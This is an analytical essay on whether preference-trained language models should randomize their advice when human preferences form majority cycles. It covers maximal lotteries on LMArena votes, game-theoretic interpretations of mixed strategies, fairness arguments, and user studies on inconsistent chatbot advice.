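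The order of presentation can strongly affect a judge's choice. When Hosseini and colleagues compared methods based on Qwen3-0.6B, their judge's choice changed with the order for 38% to 55% of pairs. They counted these conflicts as draws, but a developer who asked the judge only once about each pair would record them as preferences, and some of those could form cycles.

### A lottery over models on LMArena

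The largest set of human judgements comes from LMArena, a website where users submit a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues used its votes from April to July 2025 to compute a maximal lottery over 23 models. They kept only votes on prompts in the four most common languages, which left 37,109. The lottery gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100%, and no other model beat it in the pooled votes.

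Large-scale human voting can produce a clear winner even with 23 options. But the options here are whole models, and the votes are pooled over thousands of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro could win overall even if people's preferences among the possible answers to a particular prompt formed a cycle. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model trained on such votes would vary its advice.

When Khalaf and colleagues computed a separate lottery for each language, the results differed sharply.

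| Prompt language | Votes | Average votes per pair of models | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, o4 Mini 20%, DeepSeek R1 5% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 | o3 100% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 | seven models, led by DeepSeek R1 with 31% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 | five models, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 45% |

Three of the four languages have no winner, but the samples are small. With ten votes on a pair, a split of 7 to 3 or wider occurs about a third of the time even if users are evenly divided. Different users also judge different pairs, using their own prompts, so a cycle may arise because the comparisons involved different people and tasks. The mixtures with the most models appear in the two languages with the fewest votes, as one would expect if chance created many of the cycles.

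Even the English lottery depends on a few votes. Across 115 English comparisons, o4 Mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by at most three votes, since Gemini's lowest win rate against any model was 48.7%. If two of o4 Mini's voters had chosen Gemini instead, Gemini would have beaten both of the other models in the lottery.

A test by Khalaf and colleagues also suggests that the lotteries fit noise. They computed the pooled lottery from 80% of the votes, and its worst-case win rate was about six percentage points lower on the remaining 20% than on the votes used to compute it.

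Whether a Condorcet winner exists also depends on the mix of users. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two language groups and three models. The first group prefers model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. The second group agrees except that it prefers model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If the first group makes up 51% of users, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. If the first group's share falls to 49%, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each and model 2 about 1% of the time. A small change in how many users of each language take part could therefore shift the lottery from a single answer to an almost even mixture of two.

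Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries* to reduce this sensitivity. Their version for the four languages maximizes the lottery's lowest win rate against any rival in any language group. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a 36% chance of being selected, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27%, and Claude Opus 4 7%.

| Prompt language | Worst-case win rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Worst-case win rate, robust lottery |
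|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The robust lottery did three to four percentage points worse in English and Polish, but 15 points better in Russian and 11 points better in Chinese. When tested on new votes instead of the votes used to compute it, it dropped by only about two points, compared with six for the ordinary lottery.

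This randomness comes from disagreement between groups, not from a majority cycle. Suppose one group prefers answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and another prefers B to A by 60 to 40. If the first group is larger, A is the Condorcet winner and the ordinary lottery always gives it. But in the second group, always giving A has a win rate of only 40% against B. Giving each answer half the time raises the lowest win rate in either group to 45%, so the robust lottery randomizes even though two answers cannot form a cycle. It also violates population-consistency, one of the two requirements that only maximal lotteries satisfy together. A developer who trains a model for this objective is choosing to randomize to protect the smaller group, and more data would not remove the need for it while the groups disagree.

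## What the probabilities mean when a user gets one answer

A model may vary its advice because a population's preferences form a cycle, because a small sample of votes happens to form one, or because its developer wants to protect a smaller group of users. In all three cases, the argument for randomizing is about the model's probabilities over all its possible answers, but each user sees only one of those answers.

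The maximal lottery's guaranteed 50% win rate is an average over the answers the model might draw and the people who might judge them, and it applies only before the draw. Whichever answer the model gives about the novel, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

A company with many users still benefits from the average. If a million people asked the question and each compared the reply she got with one from a rival that always offered praise, the assistant's win rate would almost certainly fall within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. A single user makes only one comparison, and her chance of preferring the assistant's reply depends on her own ranking.

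| User's ranking | Gets her first choice | Gets her second choice | Gets her last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (40% of people) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| B, C, A (35%) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| C, A, B (25%) | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Average over everyone | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |

People whose first choice is gentle criticism fare worst, because half the time they get the blunt verdict, which they consider worse than no criticism at all.

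### What 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 measure

The probabilities don't measure how popular each answer is. Gentle criticism is the first choice of 35% of people but gets a probability of 0.2, while praise gets 0.3 despite being the first choice of only 25%. The lottery also doesn't maximize the share of users who get their first choice, which is 34.5% under the lottery and would be 40% if the model always gave the blunt verdict.

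A formula from Pásztor and colleagues helps explain the mismatch. In this kind of cycle, each answer's probability is 1 minus twice the share of people who rank it *second*. Gentle criticism is the second choice of 40%, so it gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Its probability depends on the margin by which praise beats the blunt verdict, and the only people who prefer the blunt verdict to praise are the 40% who rank the blunt verdict first and gentle criticism second.

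An answer can therefore become more probable as fewer people rank it first. If the three groups made up 49%, 30% and 21% of the population, the probability of praise would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, although almost half the population would now rank it last.

The probabilities don't measure confidence either. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1 even if 49% of people prefer something else. The lottery also stays the same if every margin shrinks by the same factor. Suppose only a tenth of the population holds the views in the example, and the rest divide equally among all six possible rankings. The majorities shrink from 65%, 75% and 60% to 51.5%, 52.5% and 51%, but the model still gives the three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A user who learned that her advice had a probability of 0.5 therefore couldn't tell whether the majorities were large or barely above half.

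### Proportions without a coin toss

Game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy describes. On one reading, the probabilities are proportions of a population, and nobody has to randomize. Brandt describes a process that produces such proportions. For the novel, we could imagine 3,000 advice columnists, each of whom always gives one of the three answers. In most rounds, two columnists meet at random, a random reader picks the answer she prefers, and the loser adopts the winner's answer. Very rarely, a columnist switches to a random answer. With enough columnists and rounds, the proportions are likely to be close to the maximal lottery, with about 1,500 columnists giving the blunt verdict, 600 giving gentle criticism and 900 giving praise.

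Brandl and colleagues add that the probabilities can also stand for shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget. A radio station that divided its airtime among three kinds of music in these proportions would give every listener some of each. But a user who asks about the novel once gets only one of the possible answers, such as the blunt verdict.

This reading accurately describes an assistant's total output. Out of a million replies, about 500,000 would recommend the blunt verdict. But the reading doesn't explain why a particular user should get one answer and not another. Readers can choose a columnist whose approach they like, whereas the assistant assigns its answers at random. If it could match answers to users correctly, everyone would get their first choice. Pásztor and colleagues note the same difficulty, that developers usually train a model on a population's preferences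 although it then has to serve one individual at a time.

### A rival who has to guess

On the traditional reading of these probabilities, a player actually randomizes, so that her opponent can't predict what she will do. But someone who asks an assistant for advice isn't trying to outguess it, and the assistant would lose nothing if the user knew its answer in advance. Unpredictability protects the developer, whose model may compete with others in blind comparisons.

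Even for the developer, the argument for these exact proportions is indirect. Against a rival that randomizes in these proportions, the blunt verdict, gentle criticism and praise each win 50% of the time, so the model would do just as well by always giving any one of them. The proportions matter only because a rival could exploit a model that departed from them. If the model gave the blunt verdict 60% of the time and the other two answers 20% each, a rival that always offered praise would win 51% of the time. That is a small loss for the developer, but the change would give one user in ten a different answer.

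### Private reasons and other people's beliefs

John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a player can look random to her opponents while having a definite reason for every choice. Small private considerations alter each player's payoffs from one occasion to the next. In each round of rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player might slightly prefer one of the three options. If her opponent is equally likely to pick any of them, all three do equally well against him, so she picks the one she prefers. He can't observe her preference and sees only how often she picks each option. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, these frequencies approach those of the mixed strategy as the private considerations become negligible. Game theorists call this *purification*.

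An assistant would fit this account if something about the user's situation led it to choose one answer. One user might mention that her friend is about to send the novel to publishers, and another that the friend wrote it for her grandchildren. But such details are part of the prompt, and the lottery is a distribution over replies to a single prompt. Two people who type the same words can get different advice only because of a random number generator. If the details did decide the answer, the variation would be useful, but there would be no reason to expect proportions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, since they would depend on how many users had friends who were about to approach publishers.

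Robert Aumann, partly in work with Adam Brandenburger, interpreted the probabilities in a mixed strategy as beliefs. The player chooses one option, and the probabilities describe what other people expect her to choose. An assistant that always gave the blunt verdict could satisfy this interpretation as long as its rivals didn't know this. But the rivals would soon find out, because anyone can ask a public assistant the same question a hundred times. A user's uncertainty about the reply ends when she reads it.

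In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) used mixed strategies as one of three cases to argue that the conventional interpretation of a strategy doesn't match how game theorists apply the term. He held that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. The assistant's plan is to recommend the blunt verdict half the time, gentle criticism a fifth of the time and praise the rest of the time. This plan is optimal because no rival can beat it on average, which has nothing to do with the friend or her book.

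Rubinstein also argued that a good model in game theory should represent a situation as the decision makers perceive it, even if that differs from the physical rules. A developer may well see preference training as a contest between policies, but a user who wants to know what to tell her friend almost certainly doesn't see her question as one.

When a person asks once, she can use the probabilities to predict the reply before reading it and to estimate what other people who ask the same question will get. Neither the proportions nor the protection against rivals gives her a reason to follow the advice she received. She might still accept the random draw if it were a fair way to settle a disagreement between her and the other users.

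### Equal claims and fair chances

Brandl and colleagues recall that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and that this was widely seen as a main feature of its democracy. They also cite Zeckhauser's 1969 warning that refusing to consider lotteries can lead to outcomes that many people find unfair. They accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but suggest that a small group voting repeatedly on where to meet might welcome one.

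In their view, acceptance of a rule depends partly on how much it randomizes and partly on how much voters dislike risk. Maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, a situation Condorcet regarded as a tie, whereas random dictatorship randomizes in almost every election. Risk matters most when a decision doesn't recur. Coworkers who draw lots every day to decide where to have lunch can expect good and bad draws to balance out. An assistant also answers the same question many times, but mostly for different people, so the decision repeats for the company but usually not for the user.

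Repetition wouldn't solve every problem, because majority margins measure how often people prefer one answer to another, not how strongly. Suppose a user from the 40% would score the blunt verdict at 10, gentle criticism at 9 and praise at 0. The lottery gives her something better than gentle criticism 50% of the time and something worse 30% of the time, so she favours it by the measure that defines the lottery. But its average score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.8, which is lower than the 9 she would get from gentle criticism every time.

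Other defences of lotteries don't rely on repetition. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered a case where only one of two people can receive a benefit. The total benefit is the same whether the first person gets it for certain or they toss a coin, but Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives the second person a chance. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a donated kidney, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance of it.

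Unlike kidneys, advice isn't scarce, since giving one user gentle criticism doesn't deprive anyone else of it. Users compete only because the model can't distinguish between people who type the same words, so they all have to share one policy. A supporter of lotteries could reasonably say that each group then deserves some chance of getting the answer it wants.

However, this argument supports a different lottery, called random dictatorship. If every person has an equal claim, a group's chance of getting its first choice should be proportional to its size, so the probabilities here should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Brandl and colleagues credit random dictatorship with a high degree of fairness, and it is the only efficient kind of rule that never gives a voter a reason to misreport her preferences. The maximal lottery instead gives the group of 35% a smaller chance of its favourite answer than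 the group of 25%. When 51% support one answer, the maximal lottery gives the other 49% no chance of getting their favourite, although Broome's argument applies equally to them. The two rules agree in the symmetric cycle, where each group makes up a third of the population.

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) on the ground that they keep reasons out of a decision, which helps when the reasons are likely to be bad ones, such as bribery or prejudice. A draw with fixed probabilities could keep a developer from making its assistant flatter users so that they come back, but the developer also controls the training that sets the probabilities. A draw also excludes good reasons, which is a serious drawback in an adviser.

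### The reasons behind a piece of advice

Suppose the model randomly selects gentle criticism and explains that the friend will then learn something without feeling crushed. That is a reason to choose gentle criticism, but it doesn't explain why this user got it instead of the blunt verdict, which the same model recommends two and a half times as often and can defend equally well. The user got gentle criticism because of the random draw, which the reply doesn't mention. A doctor who rolled a die to choose between two treatments, and then explained only the merits of the one selected, would be hiding something that most patients would want to know.

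One possible defence of randomizing is that if several replies are acceptable, a random choice among them must be acceptable too. Brandl and colleagues report that Fishburn took a similar view of collective decisions, where he thought it would be unnatural to accept two lotteries but reject a random choice between them. The defence is convincing when the reasons for each reply are balanced. For example, a doctor who considers two treatments equally good can toss a coin and tell the patient so.

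But the majority cycle about the novel only describes how people divide. It doesn't show that the reasons are balanced. Everyone in the example has a definite ranking of the three answers, and one of the three groups may be right.

### Taste, value and fact

Choosing an answer at random does little harm on questions of taste. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when preferences among colours form a symmetric cycle, giving each colour an equal chance would be "more aligned" than always giving the same one. That is plausible for colours, since none of them is correct and nobody is worse off for hearing "green". Random choice also does little harm when an internet radio station picks the next song, one of the uses Brandl and colleagues suggest for maximal lotteries. But if a user has said what she likes, her taste should matter more than the majority preferences of the population.

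On questions of fact, a cycle is no reason to vary the answer. Suppose the question is which of three drugs cures an infection fastest, and doctors' opinions divide in the same way as opinions about the novel. One drug is the fastest however the doctors vote, and their votes are evidence about which one it is, which is how Condorcet treated votes on such questions. H. Peyton Young later showed that, under simple assumptions about voters' errors, the Kemeny rule finds the ranking most likely to be correct. For these votes, that ranking is A, B, C.

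Randomizing would make the assistant wrong more often, even if the probabilities did measure confidence. Suppose the evidence gives drug A a 50% chance of being the fastest, B 20% and C 30%. An assistant that always named A would be right 50% of the time. One that named A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30% would be right 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 38% of the time. The assistant would serve a user better by giving the most likely answer and saying how uncertain it is.

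Varying the answer can make sense when many people will act on the same uncertain advice. If an assistant recommends one variety of wheat to every farmer in a region and that variety proves vulnerable to disease, the whole harvest could fail. Recommending several varieties would reduce that risk. But the right proportions would depend on how likely failure is and how much damage it would do, and a majority cycle among annotators provides no information about either.

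Questions of value are harder to classify because people disagree about whether they have correct answers. Someone who thinks they do should want the assistant to look for the best-supported answer, as in the drug example. Someone who thinks they don't might treat them as matters of taste, but the randomly chosen answer often affects a third person, such as the friend who wrote the novel, whom nobody asked to rank the answers.

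Most requests for advice raise questions of both fact and value. Here, the best reply depends on whether blunt criticism would make the friend give up writing, and on whether honesty matters more than her feelings. A preference comparison records only which reply an annotator chose, so a cycle could reflect annotators' different beliefs about how friends react. In that case, the remedy would be to find out more about this friend.

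### One reply for a thousand senders

Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, has published a document called Claude's constitution. Anthropic describes it as a crucial part of Claude's training that directly shapes its behavior, but admits that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. In a section on avoiding harm, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. Because their needs and intentions differ, Anthropic writes, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

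The constitution's example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the 1,000 senders might want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer. Claude should refuse a sufficiently dangerous request even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others.

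This resembles a maximal lottery, because both account for everyone who might send the prompt. But Anthropic tells Claude to look for the *best* way to respond, and the passage doesn't mention giving different senders different answers. In game theory, always giving the same response to a prompt is called a pure strategy.

A pure strategy is also sufficient if the aim is to do as much good as possible across the 1,000 people. Let u(a) be the average benefit to them of answer a, after subtracting any harm. A model that gives each answer with probability p(a) produces an average benefit of the sum of p(a) × u(a). This is a weighted average of the u(a) values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Randomizing helps with a different kind of aim, such as raising the lowest win rate against any rival.

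Suppose 1,000 people ask about the novel, with the three rankings in the same proportions as before. If a first choice benefits everyone equally, and a second choice benefits everyone equally but less, we can compare the policies by how many people get their first choice and how many get their second.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the blunt verdict | 400 | 250 | 350 |
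| Always gentle criticism | 350 | 400 | 250 |
| Always praise | 250 | 350 | 400 |
| Maximal lottery, on average | 345 | 310 | 345 |

Always giving gentle criticism is better than the lottery on this measure, however much a first choice is worth compared with a second, because five more people get their first choice and 95 fewer get their last. Gentle criticism also beats always giving the blunt verdict if moving someone from their last choice to their second is worth more than a third as much as moving them from their last to their first. Otherwise the blunt verdict is best. A developer who applied Anthropic's test to this question would therefore settle on one answer, but to choose it they would need to know how much each answer helps people, which majority votes don't measure.

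Randomizing could defeat the purpose of refusing dangerous requests. If the model refused nine times out of ten, a person who wanted the information could keep asking until it answered.

In the constitution's section on honesty, Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid conveying more confidence than it has, and wants its visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. A model that reasons before it replies might meet the second requirement even if it randomizes, because the draw could happen while it writes the reasoning. It would sample one argument rather than another, and its recommendation would follow from that argument. The first requirement is harder to meet. If the model tells a user that gentle criticism is clearly right, although it gives other advice in 80% of conversations, it expresses more confidence than its policy supports. It could avoid this by presenting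 gentle criticism as one reasonable view among several.

Anthropic's honesty rules would also exclude some mixtures. The rules apply to Claude's own assertions, so they don't settle whether it may advise a user to offer her friend only praise. But if the novelist asked Claude for its own opinion, it couldn't honestly call a weak book good in 30% of conversations, even if the maximal lottery gave praise that probability. Anthropic rules out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike.

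The constitution's strongest support for varied answers is its concern that Claude talks to so many people that it could make their views more alike. If every user got the blunt verdict, the assistant might gradually change how people talk to their friends about their work, and a lottery would spread that influence over three kinds of advice. But each user would still hear only one recommendation and might not learn that there were others. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to help people reason for themselves, and Claude can do both while giving everyone the same reply.

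## How varying answers appear to users

A reply drawn at random looks the same as one that the model always gives. A user can notice the variation only by comparing replies to the same question or to related ones.

If a model gives answer a with probability p(a), two independent replies both give a with probability p(a)². Adding these up over all the answers gives the probability that the replies agree, so they disagree with probability

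1 − Σ p(a)².

For the novel, the probability that two people who each ask once get different advice is 1 − (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.09) = 0.62. In a symmetric cycle such as rock-paper-scissors, it is 0.67, the highest possible with three answers.

A user's chance of getting a different answer when she asks again depends on her first reply. A second, independent reply differs 50% of the time if the first was the blunt verdict, 70% if it was praise, and 80% if it was gentle criticism.

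The probability that n replies all agree is the sum of p(a)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

| Replies compared | All agree, novel example | All agree, symmetric cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 33% |
| 3 | 16% | 11% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.005% |

A lopsided lottery is harder to notice. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, only about a tenth of pairs disagree.

These figures apply to a single prompt with a majority cycle. If one prompt in ten had a cycle like the one about the novel, and the model always gave the same advice on the rest, a user who repeated all her prompts would get different advice on about 6% of them.

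### Different words and different advice

The probabilities in the formula must be those of kinds of advice, not of exact texts. If each kind of advice about the novel had 100 equally likely wordings, two replies would differ in wording 99.6% of the time but in advice only 62% of the time.

Researchers usually separate changes in wording from changes in verdict by making the model choose from a fixed list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) did this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. It could explain its choice freely, but only a different verdict counted as a change.

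Free-form advice is harder to compare because researchers must first sort it into categories. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let the models answer freely, they used another language model to sort the replies into the same five categories. Two people who sorted 100 of the replies by hand agreed on only 66% of them, but on 89% when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator. A study that uses fine categories can therefore mistake a shift of emphasis for a change of advice.

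Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), five people used interfaces that showed repeated answers to whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. They noticed that the structure and focus of the explanations changed. Some said they trusted the system no less, because the main answer stayed the same.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

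When a user repeats a question in the same conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the new prompt, so the second reply is not an independent draw and the formula doesn't apply. People's preferences may also differ for the new prompt. Someone who asks twice may be dissatisfied with the first answer or want to check whether the model will give it again, and annotators might prefer different replies in these two cases.

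A changed answer helps a user who wants something different. In Stackelberg learning, the model also learns to improve its previous answer on request. If asked about the novel, it would start with the blunt verdict, then switch to praise, then to gentle criticism, since each answer beats the one before it. Every user would have seen her favourite by the third reply.

Independent draws from the lottery take longer to show a user her favourite answer. Pásztor and colleagues calculate that in a symmetric cycle, she has a 56% chance of seeing it within two draws and 70% within three. For the novel, the averages are 55% and 69%, but people who like gentle criticism best have only a 49% chance of seeing it within three draws.

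An unexplained reversal fails a user who wants to know whether the first answer was right. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examines students' chats with ChatGPT, includes conversations in which ChatGPT contradicted its earlier answer and apologized. The students often caught such errors and showed frustration or asked for a correction.

In a new session, the model has no record of its earlier answer unless the assistant carries memories between conversations. The draws are then independent, so the 62% figure applies. A user who gets contradictory advice gets no apology or explanation, because nothing in the second conversation refers to the first.

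The same 62% chance of different answers applies when two users type the same prompt and compare answers. If two friends of the novelist ask what to tell her, there is a 30% chance that the assistant advises one to give a blunt verdict and the other to offer only praise. If five friends ask, there is a 97% chance that they don't all get the same advice. The novelist may then notice the inconsistency even though she never used the assistant.

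Answers can also vary across related questions. Suppose a user asks about her friend's weak novel and later about her brother's equally weak screenplay, and people's preferences are the same in both cases. The model draws each answer separately, so 62% of the time it recommends a different approach for the brother. She might reasonably conclude that the two cases differ in some important way.

The Nash objective does not penalize an assistant for taking different approaches to two questions from the same user. The win rate is an average over prompts and depends only on the probabilities of the answers to each prompt. An assistant that chose one approach at random for each user and applied it to both questions would have the same win rate as one that chose separately for each question.

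Related answers can also conflict without any randomness. Suppose a user asks whether publishing the book would embarrass her friend, whether one should always warn a friend who is about to embarrass herself, and whether to advise this friend against publishing. A third of people would answer yes to all three. Another third think the book would embarrass her but that one need not always give a warning, so they answer yes, no, no. The rest think one should always give a warning but that the book wouldn't embarrass her, so they answer no, yes, no. The majority answer is therefore yes to the first question, yes to the second, and no to the third, each by two thirds. A model that followed the majority each time would accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it arises even though every question has a Condorcet winner.

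Most tests of models' moral judgement have not checked for such conflicts. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) criticises them for mainly measuring whether a model can produce plausible judgements, not whether those judgements are consistent across contexts and phrasings.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

Advice can also vary without a majority cycle, because preference training with a strong penalty leaves some probability on less popular answers, and sampling sometimes picks them. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer about the novel equally often, two replies differ 47% of the time after reward training and 65% of the time after Nash learning. With τ = 0.01, they differ 0.2% of the time after reward training and 62% after Nash learning.

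Even a model that never randomizes can give a different answer when a question is reworded. This matters most when users compare answers, since two people seldom describe a problem in the same words. If they were on opposite sides of a quarrel, they will probably also describe it from different points of view.

Small differences can remain when developers set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. In the usual double-precision format, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in different orders at different times. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the software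 picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Developers also replace their models, so someone who asks again after a few months may be using a different model under the same name. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

A user can't tell these causes apart by looking at two replies. A developer can isolate some of them by sending the same prompt to the same model version many times, first at the normal temperature and then at zero. But to attribute the variation to a majority cycle, the developer would also need to know people's preferences among the answers.

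### How much models vary on moral questions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of phrasing. They ran each unedited post three times and compared the most common verdict with the verdict on edited versions. Small edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a trivial detail. Other edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, they asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it.

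| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Verdict changed by small edits | Changed by point of view | Changed by explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits have little effect beyond sampling noise. This is true on average, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict almost twice as often after small edits as expected from the noise figure. Changing the point of view clearly had a larger effect than repeating the question. Of the verdict changes caused by editing the posts, 58% reversed whether the narrator was to blame, though some of these edits were designed to sway the verdict.

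Three draws from the lottery about the novel fail to agree 84% of the time, so a model that followed it would vary far more on repeated runs than any of these models did. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.4, which makes the most likely verdict even more likely, so they would probably vary more in ordinary use. Even so, the models can't have chosen among verdicts as evenly as the lottery does on more than a small share of the posts.

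They also drew 15 verdicts for each of 200 posts and calculated the entropy, on a scale where 0 means a model always gave the same verdict and 1 means it gave all five equally often. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A model that chose among three of the verdicts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would score 0.64.

Newer models also appear steady. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro medical cases in which values conflict. When the researchers repeated a case, the models departed from their own most common decision 3% of the time. The lottery about the novel would depart from its most common answer half the time. When the researchers paraphrased the phrases that expressed a value, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, the models departed from the original decision less than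 9% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3%.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that models from five families, including GPT-5.5, each gave the same verdict on both versions of a paraphrased scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, any one model's true rate of consistency could be about 20 percentage points lower.

Reward training with a weak penalty produces an almost constant answer whether or not people's preferences contain a cycle, so low variation doesn't show that preferences on these questions have no cycles. But the results do suggest that users would find a model that followed a lottery like the one about the novel much less predictable on such questions than the assistants they know.

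### People who read one answer

Most users won't check a language model's answer. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied on a model's advice 83% of the time on the first trial, before they had seen how accurate it was. They relied on it less only after feedback showed that it was failing.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times, each time in a new conversation, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. To test how inconsistent advice affects people who see only one version, the researchers kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one answer.

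The participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, they could switch a runaway trolley to a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Half of the conditions named ChatGPT as the source, and the others attributed the same text to "a moral advisor".

People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, the advice changed which side had the majority. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they claimed they would have made also differed according to the advice they had read.

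If people respond to advice about a friend's novel in the same way, the random draw would influence what they believe as well as what they read. A user who happened to be advised to praise the novel might come to think she had always favoured praising it.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the advice and its source afterwards. People who paid less attention may have been less influenced, so the effect among all readers could be smaller. The researchers also reworded the question between conversations, so the contradictory answers may have come from the phrasing rather than the sampling. This made no difference to the participants, who saw only one answer and didn't know that another existed.

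ChatGPT's advice also influences decisions beyond trolley problems. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that advice from ChatGPT affected decisions about as much as expert advice. ChatGPT's advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

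### People who see a contradiction

People who notice a contradiction become more careful, but many still follow the advice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Participants who saw it change its answer often asked follow-up questions. One noticed that it had given two different years for Tesla's first car, checked the details over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. Others became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer.

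In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but included population figures that put the share at about half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

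The contradictions arose by chance in answers to three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. They also appeared within a single reply, where a careful reader could find them without asking again. Even so, about 70% of people accepted the wrong answer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants also relied less on inconsistent responses than on consistent ones, but their answers still agreed with the inconsistent responses 62% of the time. Among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines, the agreement rate was 57%.

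Another experiment showed people contradictory replies side by side, which is closer to what a user would see if she asked a randomizing model several times. The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and then showed them one, two or three passages written by a language model. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Among the people who saw a single passage or several that agreed, 57 had first given a different answer, and 54 of them switched to the model's. When one of three passages contradicted the other two, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority's answer.

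Participants who saw contradictory passages thought the model was less capable. But they scored higher on comprehension questions after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the conditions, such as how many passages were correct. Some said the conflict had made them stop and think. When shown three passages, others simply chose the answer that appeared twice.

Counting answers makes sense when a model is unsure of a fact, but it would mislead people who asked about the novel. In 82% of cases, someone who requested three independent replies would get the same advice at least twice. They might think this advice was better supported, but the lottery's probabilities don't measure confidence or popularity. In the study with the Jupiter question, one participant said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google."

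None of these experiments used a model trained towards a maximal lottery, and no known user study has tested one. Most also asked factual questions, where contradictory answers can't both be right. Users may be more tolerant of varying answers when they ask for advice, such as what to tell a friend. A better test would give people advice on questions where majority preferences form a cycle, show some of them a second reply, and tell some in advance that the model varies its advice.

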